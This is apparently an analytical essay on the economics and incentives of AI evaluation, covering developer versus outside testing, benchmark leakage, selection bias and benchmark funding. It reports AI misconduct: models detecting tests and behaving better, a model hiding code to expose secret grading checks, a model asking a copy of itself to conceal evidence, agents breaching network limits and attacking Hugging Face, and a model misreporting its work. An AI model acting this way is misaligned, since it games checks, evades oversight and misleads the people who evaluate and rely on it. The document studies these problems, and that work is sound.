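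Benchmarks also become less useful over time because their items leak. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites an earlier study of 17 agent benchmarks, in which seven had no held-out set and only five held back the kind of task they needed to. Jaffe and Sherburn keep all their tasks secret, so outsiders can't run their benchmark without their help. METR has to find a computing provider that stores no data before it can test an openly released model, so that its private tasks stay protected.

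Confidential access to models brings further security costs. Open Philanthropy expected rising security requirements to make outside testing harder. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's own site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. This adds travel and waiting time, and the rest of the team can't check the work.

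### Models that recognise a test

An extra difficulty in evaluating alignment is that a model may notice the test and behave better than usual. In its report for December to February, METR stated that AI systems typically know when they are being tested, can choose to behave better, and do so. A low rate of misconduct could therefore mean either that the model is safe or that the test was unconvincing.

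METR was exploring highly realistic simulations, but did not know whether they would be feasible. It was also exploring ways to detect when a model recognises a test, by monitoring its written reasoning or measuring its internal activity. All of this work needs specialists. A realistic scenario also takes longer to write than a folder of five files, because a believable workplace has years of old messages, half-finished projects and irrelevant detail. If later models learn to recognise the scenario, the evaluator has to write another.

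A clean test result may be a reason to investigate further. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found that the model reasoned about the test environment and often cheated. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR was somewhat reassured that these tendencies were fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported them, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a future model showed much less misconduct, METR would worry that training had taught it to avoid detection. It concluded that a conventional test before release can't settle this question, because the evidence is inside the developer's own systems.

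### Models that cheat

METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. On one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret checks that would decide its score. On another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

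METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways. It got about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, which is its usual practice, more than 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it discarded the runs with cheating. The 71-hour estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding those runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

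The highest result is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from how people classified and handled some of the runs. Software can help with classification. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and in mid-2025 an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. But several people still check each flagged run, and their decisions affect the result more because the suite has so few long tasks.

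METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Instead, it relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. An evaluator can therefore pay for a full test and still have to base its conclusion on other evidence, including the developer's own figures.

Better task design may prevent some of this. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor examine every run, then checked each suspected case by hand. They found no cheating in the final submissions of the four newest leading models, which they credit partly to careful instructions and tasks that leave few opportunities to cheat. Their tasks and setup differ too much from METR's for a direct comparison, but METR also believes that the wording of a task affects how often models cheat. Qu and colleagues similarly found that clear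 limits reduced overstepping.

Cheating is part of what an alignment tester wants to measure, so the tester can't simply discard a run in which the agent appears to cheat. Someone has to decide whether the agent understood that the method was forbidden or found an unintended solution that the instructions allowed, and that usually means reading the record of the run.

### A budget for one year

The following budget covers a hypothetical outside evaluator that tests every major release from five developers. Every input is an assumption:

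5 developers × 4 releases × ($35,600 for repeated runs + $150,000 for staff time) + $5 million for new tests = about $8.7 million

| Input | Assumed value | Yearly cost | Total if this input doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases per year | 20 | $3.7 million | $12.4 million |
| Repeated runs per release | $35,600 | $0.7 million | $9.4 million |
| Staff time per release | $150,000 | $3.0 million | $11.7 million |
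| New tests per year | $5 million | $5.0 million | $13.7 million |

The yearly cost of releases in the first row is the sum of the costs of the runs and staff time below it, so adding up the column would count those costs twice.

Twenty releases a year is close to the recent pace. Between July 2025 and May 2026, METR added 15 models from five developers to its results page and named three more that it had not measured. OpenAI and Anthropic released 13 of these 18 models, so an even split of four per developer is unrealistic.

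*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives $320,000 for eight repeats of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard with nine models, or about $35,600 per model, which is the figure used here for runs. It is a fair allowance for tasks of ordinary length, and roughly three times what Jaffe and Sherburn spent testing Claude Opus 5.5.

The figure for staff time is the least certain. At the middle of the salary range METR advertised in 2026, $150,000 pays for about 22 weeks of one researcher's time, before benefits and office costs. If four people could test a model in two weeks, their salaries would come to about $54,000 and the whole budget would fall to $6.8 million, but two weeks would leave little time for difficult cases such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

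The nearest published figure for new tests comes from METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November. METR told donors that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. One of those areas covers measuring capabilities, including longer tasks, but also other research. If new tests cost half as much as assumed, the total would be $6.2 million.

New tests affect the total most, accounting for 57% of it. Runs account for 8%, so halving the price of computing would save only about $360,000. Runs cost more than new tests if the evaluator needs very long runs or has to rule out rare failures. For example, 3,000 clean runs at $300 each would cost $900,000 per release and raise the total to $26 million, most of it for runs. The budget excludes secure facilities, legal work and management.

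Evaluators could reduce their combined bill by sharing run records and tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* recommends that they publish full records of their runs so that others don't pay to repeat them. With the inputs above, that could save each evaluator at most the $0.7 million for runs. Sharing the tests could save much more, but every additional organisation that holds the secret items makes a leak more likely.

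## What goes wrong when developers test their own systems

A developer that tests its own model avoids some of these costs, since it already has the model, the computing power and the usage records. But its staff decide which risks to test, how hard to look for bad behaviour, which version of the model to test, what result would be unacceptable, and what to publish. These decisions can change the result even if no one falsifies a figure, and the company has a stake in all of them because it earns money by releasing the model. An outside auditor paid by the company may feel similar pressure.

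### Which risks to test

Every test takes staff time and may turn up something the company would rather not publish. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to prioritise tests for risks that customers ask about or the law covers. An outsider can see which topics a system card omits, but not whether the developer skipped the test or withheld the result.

The largest study of such omissions concerns social impacts, not alignment. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models, and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from outsiders. It covered seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. A report scored 0 on a topic if it had no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail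 to interpret the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations 2.64.

Part of that gap comes from how Reuel and colleagues assembled the two groups. They scored developers' reports on all seven topics, so a report that ignored a topic got a zero for it. They found outside papers by searching for each topic and kept only peer-reviewed ones, which made a zero unlikely. The scores measure how much a report discloses, so a detailed report of a bad test can still score well.

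The trend over time is better evidence about incentives. Reporting on environmental costs fell from an average of 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Developers had already reported these costs, so a lack of methods can't explain the fall. Reuel and colleagues held ten interviews with people at AI developers. One interviewee, an employee of a for-profit company, said companies "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Sensitive content, such as hate speech, received the most consistent attention, which interviewees linked to companies' fear for their reputation.

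But commercial interest doesn't explain everything. In the reports published at release, non-profit developers averaged 0.56, the same as companies, and government developers averaged 0.36. One interviewee suggested that non-profits evaluate less widely because they have less money. For privacy and data labour, Reuel and colleagues also blame a lack of reliable methods.

Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming results about a model's abilities can help its developer commercially, because a model that could assist a hacker sounds like a powerful product. Such results also attract press coverage. Alignment evaluations mostly measure how often a model misbehaves. This is harder to turn into a headline, so Leicht expects evaluators and developers to give it too little attention.

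### How hard to look for bad behaviour

Elicitation is the work of bringing out what a model can do or tends to do. It covers the wording of requests, the tools the model gets, and the number and length of attempts. On a capability benchmark, more elicitation raises the score, which benefits the developer, as when OpenAI gave o3 far more computing power on FrontierMath. In an alignment evaluation, a longer search tends to find more misbehaviour, so the developer benefits from a short one.

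Suppose a model conceals its mistakes in 1% of runs. A developer that tests it 20 times has only an 18% chance of seeing this even once, and if it sees none, it can truthfully report that it observed no concealment. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 runs without concealment to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The developer could also get better results by stating the model's limits in the task, because Qu and colleagues found that models overstep less when the request does this.

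Developers often don't describe the effort, so outsiders can't judge it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports on chemical and biological risk with the STREAM reporting standard. Every report it covers was weak on elicitation conditions and example test questions.

### Which version to test

Developers often keep training a model or adjusting its safeguards until shortly before release. Repeating the tests on the final version can delay the launch, so a company has a reason to rely on results from an earlier version. It also has a reason to treat good and bad results differently. After a bad result, staff will change the model and test it again, but after a good one they may stop testing even if they keep changing the model.

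The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records whether each company ran its final safety tests on the version it released. Some companies confirmed that they had, and others did not mention it. Outsiders can't check these confirmations without access to both the tested and released versions.

### Where to set the threshold

Many developers promise to add safeguards or hold a model back if it reaches a certain level of danger, called a threshold. A company benefits if the threshold is high, loosely worded or still undecided when the test scores arrive. Outsiders can check when the company published the threshold and whether it changed later, but they usually can't see how close a model came to it.

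The burden of proof matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a company won't release a model that fails more than 5% of the time, and its test gives an estimated failure rate of 4%, plus or minus 3 points. The company will release the model if it needs proof of danger to hold it back, but not if it requires proof of safety.

OpenAI chose the stricter rule in August 2026. It announced that it "cannot rule out" that its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It then expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. In early September it decided that Astra had reached the critical level, and released the model with limits on its hacking abilities. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped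 by some weeks, partly because of this extra work and partly because of a pause after the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. But Leicht's argument applies here too, since a warning about critical hacking ability also advertises the model's skill.

### Which results to publish, and when

A developer gains most from a favourable result by publishing it on launch day, when customers and journalists compare models, and loses fewer sales if it publishes an unfavourable result later or never. Outsiders can see when a report was published but often not when the tests were run, and they can't tell how many results the developer withheld.

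Developers also choose which results to compare with their own. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download, found that 22 copied some or all of the scores for rival models from other reports. Only eight reran the rival models under a single setup, and only eight included any third-party evaluation. A copied score may come from an easier or harder version of the test, so readers can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or only from the test procedures.

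### How picking the best result distorts it

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, all equally good, and tests each one once. The test has a measurement error of 3 points, meaning that repeated scores for the same variant would have a standard deviation of 3 points. Some variants will score above their true level by luck and others below it. For ten draws from a normal distribution, the highest lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score overstates true performance by

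1.54 × 3 ≈ 4.6 points

on average. With two variants the overstatement would be 1.7 points, and with fifty it would be 6.7. The developer has reported a real score from a real test. A reader who sees only that score will still overestimate the model, and has no way to correct for the error without knowing how many variants the developer tried.

Choosing the variant with the lowest measured failure rate in a safety test makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose each of ten variants breaks its limits in 10% of runs, and the developer tests each one 100 times. The standard error of each measured rate is 3 percentage points, because √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100) = 0.03. The lowest of the ten measured rates will average a little under 6%. A customer who relied on it would expect about six violations in every 100 tasks but would get about ten.

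If the variants differ in quality, picking the one with the highest score also brings some real improvement. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the variants' true quality and *e* that of the measurement error. If both are normally distributed, on average *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) of the winner's lead is real. If *s* and *e* are both 3 points, the best of ten variants will score about 6.5 points above the average, and about half of that lead will be luck. The developer can remove this bias by retesting the chosen variant on new items and reporting only the second score, or it can publish all ten scores. Both remedies cost little compared with building the test, but outsiders can't tell whether the developer used them unless it describes how it selected the variant.

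The same thing happens when a developer tries ten prompts, ten scoring rules or ten subsets of tasks and reports the most flattering result. The developer may not intend to mislead anyone, because a team that tries several reasonable setups will naturally believe the one that worked best.

### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies could test unreleased variants privately and publish only the best one. Between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none.

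To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed that frustration with the leaderboard's treatment of one Cohere model had led to the study.

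LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any provider may test variants privately under a policy published in March 2024, and that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It also rejected Singh and colleagues' simulation of the gain from private testing, arguing that the size of the gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

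LMArena is right about the simulation. Singh and colleagues also describe its result inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena's reply about overlapping margins of error is weaker, because the complaint is that a developer can benefit from random error. The margins for the identical copies were about 20 points either way, or a standard deviation of about 10. With that much error, the highest score among 27 equally good variants would be about 20 points too high. That error would halve once the winning variant had collected as many new votes as it started with.

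New votes can't correct for a variant that appeals to the leaderboard's users but is no better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters, so the figure doesn't apply to the leaderboard. The version of a model on the leaderboard may also differ from the one the public can use.

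Continued voting corrects a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, but a failure rate in a system card won't be corrected unless someone pays to run the test again.

### Do outsiders get the same results?

Most published benchmark scores have no second report to check them against. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, the results differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. In 180 cases with reports from both a developer and an outsider, developers had provided none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and outsiders had provided 16.6% of them. Part of that difference may arise because some outside results come from software that logs its settings automatically.

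Different scores don't prove that anyone was biased. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compared official records from Stanford's HELM with new runs of three models on 14 of its benchmarks. Neither side had a product to sell, but the comparison still showed empty or cut-off answers, random disagreement and, on one benchmark, a completely different set of questions, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows.

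In a cleaner comparison, Epoch AI checked published scores for eight leading models from 2023 to 2025 against its own runs of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Six of the published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. For the seven models whose developers had reported a score themselves, the average difference was 1.1 points, which could be chance. However, for a single model, the comparison could detect only gaps of about 4 to 6 points or more, so it would often have missed an overstatement of 4.6 points.

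Anyone with ordinary access to a model can repeat the GPQA test and catch a false score, so GPQA is a poor guide to alignment results. In September 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from different tests of whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised limits. OpenAI reported in its system card that Astra did this better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious alarms as Sol. On 28 September, AISI published a simulation in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models.

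Both findings can be true, since a model may behave better in ordinary coding and worse in a hacking exercise. But they would lead a customer to opposite conclusions about whether Astra is an improvement, and a company that could publish only one would obviously prefer the favorable one.

### What developers do better

OpenAI's simulation also shows why developers should keep testing their own systems, since it used records from the company's own work that outsiders can't ordinarily see. In their study of social impacts, Reuel and colleagues found that only developers can report authoritatively on data sources, costs and the labour behind a model. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) treat this as a trade-off between a company's conflict of interest and its information and skill. They suggest first asking who is capable of developing a given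 evaluation and then who is suitable.

Skill matters because a badly designed outside test can mislead too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user would. Such a test can miss what an agent does when it uses tools over many steps. Staff who work with an unreleased model every day are likely to notice a new kind of behaviour before anyone outside has designed a test for it.

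Developers can also act during training, long before most outsiders see the model. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. No outside evaluator could have responded that fast without working inside the company. But access doesn't guarantee speed. Fortune reports that OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only a week after it happened.

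After that attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August. An outside evaluator could have recommended such a pause but not ordered it.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. The company's own tests had found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe.

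The same model was better at finishing difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between an agent's ability to persist through obstacles and its ability to stay within its limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI will investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

The case shows that a developer can look for bad news about its own system and act on it, which disproves the strongest version of the complaint against first-party testing. OpenAI gave up a planned launch and said so the day before its developer conference. The finding also had little publicity value, because customers are unlikely to want a model that misreports its own work, though they may be impressed by one that can break into secure systems.

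For the same reason, the case is weak evidence of what a company does when safety and sales conflict. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misdescribes the results is a defective product, and business customers would have found out. OpenAI was also under public scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported in August that the company was preparing for an expected public share sale. Another incident could have hurt OpenAI more than missing a launch. A harder test of its incentives would be a model that its customers liked and whose failures mostly harmed other people.

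A single case also can't show how often developers hold back models that do badly in their tests, because a developer can release other models with similar results and not publish those results. OpenAI's September announcement would have been the same whether the company had shelved every model that failed its standard or only one in five.

Jain's explanation, as Rai and Mint report it, describes the kinds of failure but gives no failure rates or threshold. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, and UK AISI found that model more prone to unauthorised attacks than its predecessors. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied a stricter standard to GPT-6.1 Astra or the same standard to a worse model without results for both models on the same tests.

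## How public benchmarks have been paid for

A public benchmark lets outsiders compare models on the same test, whatever each developer chooses to publish. Funding one is harder because many organisations would use the results, and each can hope that another will pay.

Suppose a benchmark costs $100,000 and ten organisations would each gain $20,000 from it. It is worth building, because the total gain is $200,000. If they split the cost equally, each pays $10,000 and ends up $10,000 ahead, but any one of them that paid for it alone would lose $80,000. Published test results fit economists' definition of a public good well, because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can exclude those who don't pay.

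Even an agreement to share the cost is fragile. If one of the ten organisations drops out, the other nine pay about $11,100 each and still gain, while the one that left gets $20,000 of value without paying. With five payers, each pays $20,000 and just breaks even. With four, each would have to pay $25,000, which is more than the benchmark is worth to them, so nobody builds it.

A benchmark is generally worth building if its users' combined gains exceed its cost, but a single user will pay for it only if that user's own gain exceeds the cost. A developer that expected $150,000 worth of research and publicity from a benchmark would fund all of it if it cost less than that, and others could then use it for free. But the developer would have a lot of influence over what the benchmark measured and who saw the answers.

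Publishing test questions lets everyone check them but also spoils the test, a further problem that most public goods don't have. A weather forecast, for example, stays just as accurate however many people read it. Keeping the questions private prevents this and gives the owner something to sell, but the test is then no longer open to everyone.

As a partial remedy, Princeton University encrypts the full records of agents' runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and publishes them with a script that decrypts them. Researchers can read the records, but programs that scrape the web for training data collect only scrambled text. A developer that wanted to train on the records could still decrypt them.

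### Universities and volunteers

Universities have paid for benchmarks with research grants and donated computing. Stanford University published the software and the models' answers from HELM, its 2022 benchmark of language models. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, usage fees ranged from $85 for a small OpenAI model to $10,926 for AI21 Labs' J1-Jumbo, and models that Stanford ran on its own or borrowed machines took between 540 and 4,200 GPU hours each. Researchers were still comparing new runs with the published records in 2026.

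HAL's money comes from two foundations, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Schmidt Sciences, and from three Princeton programmes. OpenAI and Google donated usage credits for testing their own models. Princeton doesn't list Anthropic as a donor of credits, and the HAL team left Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 out of one benchmark because testing it would have cost about $20,000. Nobody at HAL has linked these two facts, but a project that depends on donated credits can more easily test the models of companies that donate.

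By April 2026 HAL had grown to 26,597 rollouts, and the Princeton group running it had paused adding new models. The pause was sensible for a research group, which seldom learns anything new from testing a tenth model on the same nine benchmarks and might learn more from finding a better way to measure reliability. A company choosing an agent would probably prefer results for the newest models, but it can't insist on them because it has no contract with Princeton.

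Volunteers can maintain software without a large grant. EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online group of volunteer researchers and later became a non-profit organisation. Its evaluation harness gives many benchmarks a common format, so a researcher can run them all with one program. The code is open, so if EleutherAI stopped maintaining it, anyone could copy it and continue the work.

Users of free software still have to pay to run it. EleutherAI's Pythia project released 154 snapshots of each of 16 models, taken at different points in training, which makes 2,464 versions to test. Researchers found that evaluating all of them could cost more than training the models.

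### A free leaderboard and the company behind it

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, began paying for benchmark runs itself. Its Open LLM Leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness to test models that anyone could download. Developers could submit their models and get a score for free. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists the leaderboard as archived, after it tested more than 11,000 models.

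Users disagreed about the retirement of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025. In a post on the Hugging Face site, burtenshaw listed leaderboards that other groups maintained and said it was more sustainable to "share the load" than to rely on one company. A commenter objected that the remaining leaderboards mostly covered the big providers' models, so people who trained their own had nowhere to compare them with the rest. The same commenter suggested charging for tests of large models, which are the most expensive to run.

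The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, ended its own leaderboard soon afterwards. It announced on its *Leaderboards* page that it would keep showing past results after April 2025 but accept no new submissions. In both cases the host could stop the service without giving users a say, because they had never paid for it.

Hugging Face replaced central testing with Community Evals, a system that costs it much less. As InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes, the owner of a benchmark can host a leaderboard on the site, and the leaderboard automatically collects scores from the pages where developers publish their models. The site keeps a history of every change, so a developer can't quietly replace a score. But somebody else now has to run the tests, and that will often be the developer whose model is on the leaderboard.

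In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Estrada (2026) reported that Hugging Face had revenue of roughly $150 million a year, so the price was about 86 times its revenue. Estrada concluded that Nvidia was paying mainly for the company's central position in open-source AI. A company that earns money elsewhere can easily afford to run a free leaderboard, but it can also drop the leaderboard when its strategy changes.

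Nvidia promised Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia chips. It also said its engineers could help improve model evaluation on the site. DW reported that Clem Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told CNBC he wanted to keep running a neutral platform within Nvidia. But Nvidia has a stake in how models on the site are compared, since it has published more than 500 of its own there and sells the chips that many other developers use.

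Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face may not go through. The US Department of Justice has asked whether it would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed people cited in a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Stan (2026) covered the inquiry on 28 October in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so it does not yet own Hugging Face's leaderboards and datasets.

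### Member companies and investors

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of technology companies and universities, collects dues from its members. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, grades how safely chatbots respond to requests in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime. MLCommons publishes a sample of the prompts and keeps others secret for official grading.

Dues give members a say in the organisation that writes the test, which outsiders don't get, so companies are less tempted to let others pay. Dues also spread the cost over many members, so no single company can end the work by leaving. But AILuminate has graded models from Google and Microsoft, which are both members. If several large developers disliked a strict grading rule, they could together press for a milder one. AILuminate also covers only part of alignment, because a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests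 may still delete a user's backup when it works as an agent.

LMArena, which runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, has raised money from investors. The leaderboard started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its users have always done the grading without pay. LMArena became a company in 2025 and raised $100 million that May, about a thousand times what HELM's original runs cost. It raised another $150 million in January 2026.

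With that much money, LMArena can pay for the heavy model usage that a public voting site needs. But investors expect a return, and in September 2025 the company began selling evaluations to AI developers, including those it ranks. The dispute over private testing that began that spring shows how a leaderboard's rules can favour some developers, and a developer that pays LMArena has more influence when it asks for such a rule. LMArena's owners can also close the leaderboard or restrict its data if the business fails.

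### Government software and the cost of upkeep

The British government paid for Inspect, software for writing and running AI evaluations that many outside testers now rely on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released it in May 2024, free for anyone to use or change. More than 240 people have since contributed to it, according to AISI. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, abandoned its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. METR built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes improvements to it.

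AISI has also published an Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of its testing system. It explains how to isolate untrusted code, control spending on model usage and run large models on a supercomputer. AISI points out that without such a guide, every team attempting serious evaluation has to develop most of this from scratch.

Upkeep has been harder to fund. A companion project, Inspect Evals, collects other researchers' benchmarks and adapts them to run in Inspect. It had more than 90 by September 2025, and its users included AISI, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The non-profit Arcadia Impact maintains it under contract to AISI. The project was short of money that autumn, and Arcadia Impact appealed to donors for $50,000.

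Arcadia Impact asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from one and a half. AISI had a tight budget and offered £53,000 for three months, including 20% value-added tax, which would pay for only 1.2 staff. The team calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer most bug reports and proposed changes within the time it had promised, and expected to have fewer than 45.

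Slow maintenance shifts the work to users. Six AISI staff and two from CAISI gave Arcadia Impact detailed feedback on problems with the software. Users did not fully trust some of the adapted benchmarks, so several organisations ran their own checks and duplicated each other's work. A change in other software could also break a benchmark or, worse, alter its results without anyone noticing.

Individual grant-makers covered the shortfall. Marius Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, gave $10,000 and said the project deserved hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars from a large funder. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, gave the last $20,000 and agreed that a larger funder should take over. The whole appeal came to a fifth of the lowest yearly salary that METR advertised for research staff in 2026. The collection has since grown to more than 200 evaluations.

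The users could probably have afforded to pay, but each could download the software without paying, and none was responsible for maintaining it. Funders may also prefer funding a new benchmark to repairing an old one, because a new benchmark produces a paper and a launch. Arcadia Impact similarly says that researchers have little incentive to do time-consuming quality checks after they publish a benchmark.

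### Petri, an alignment tool from a developer

AI developers also release tools they built for themselves. In October 2025 Anthropic published Petri, which tests models for tendencies such as deception and cooperation with harmful requests. One AI model, the auditor, acts out a scenario with the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcript. *Petri* (2025) describes the first release, in which researchers tested 14 leading models starting from 111 written instructions. Because the auditor improvises each conversation, publishing the instructions compromises the test less than publishing a fixed list of questions with answers would.

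Anthropic paid for the original work on Petri through its fellowship programme for researchers and has used the tool to assess every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. A rival developer might still doubt a tool under Anthropic's control, because Anthropic could choose scenarios in which Claude does well.

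To meet that concern, Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs. Mitchell (2026) reported the change in May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Meridian Labs now decides how the tool develops, so Anthropic can no longer end the project by itself. Anthropic did not give a maintenance budget in its announcement. Meridian Labs also maintains Inspect, so much of the free software for alignment testing depends on one young non-profit.

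The handover also doesn't make Anthropic's results independent. When Anthropic runs Petri on a new Claude model before release, it is still evaluating its own model.

The new version, Petri 3.0, also has an add-on called Dish, which makes tests harder for a model to recognise as tests. Dish can run a test with the model's real instructions and scaffold from a product. An outsider can do this only if the developer shares them, so the free tool is more useful to a tester with inside access.

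### FrontierMath and OpenAI

The best-documented case of a developer paying for an outside benchmark is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full version and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical advice.

Under the agreement, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI can see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI can therefore study most of a test that its rivals cannot see without its permission, but it has no right to block a bad result.

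Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without disclosing its partnership with OpenAI. Their contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose it, and Epoch AI received that permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December. Epoch AI then disclosed the partnership but still did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role, so any who objected to working for OpenAI had no chance to refuse. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them, according to The Decoder. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organization should have pushed harder for the right to be open with the mathematicians.

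Epoch AI's early explanations were not entirely consistent. In its reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, it emphasised that the contract limited what it could say. It later clarified that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and should have done so more systematically. It also described the set of 50 problems in its reply as unseen by OpenAI, but wrote in the later statement that OpenAI would receive the problems without the solutions and that the set was still unfinished.

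OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. An OpenAI employee later denied that the company had used them at all in developing o3. Even without training on the problems, a developer with the answers could use them to pick the model version or prompt that scored best, and outsiders could not check whether this had happened.

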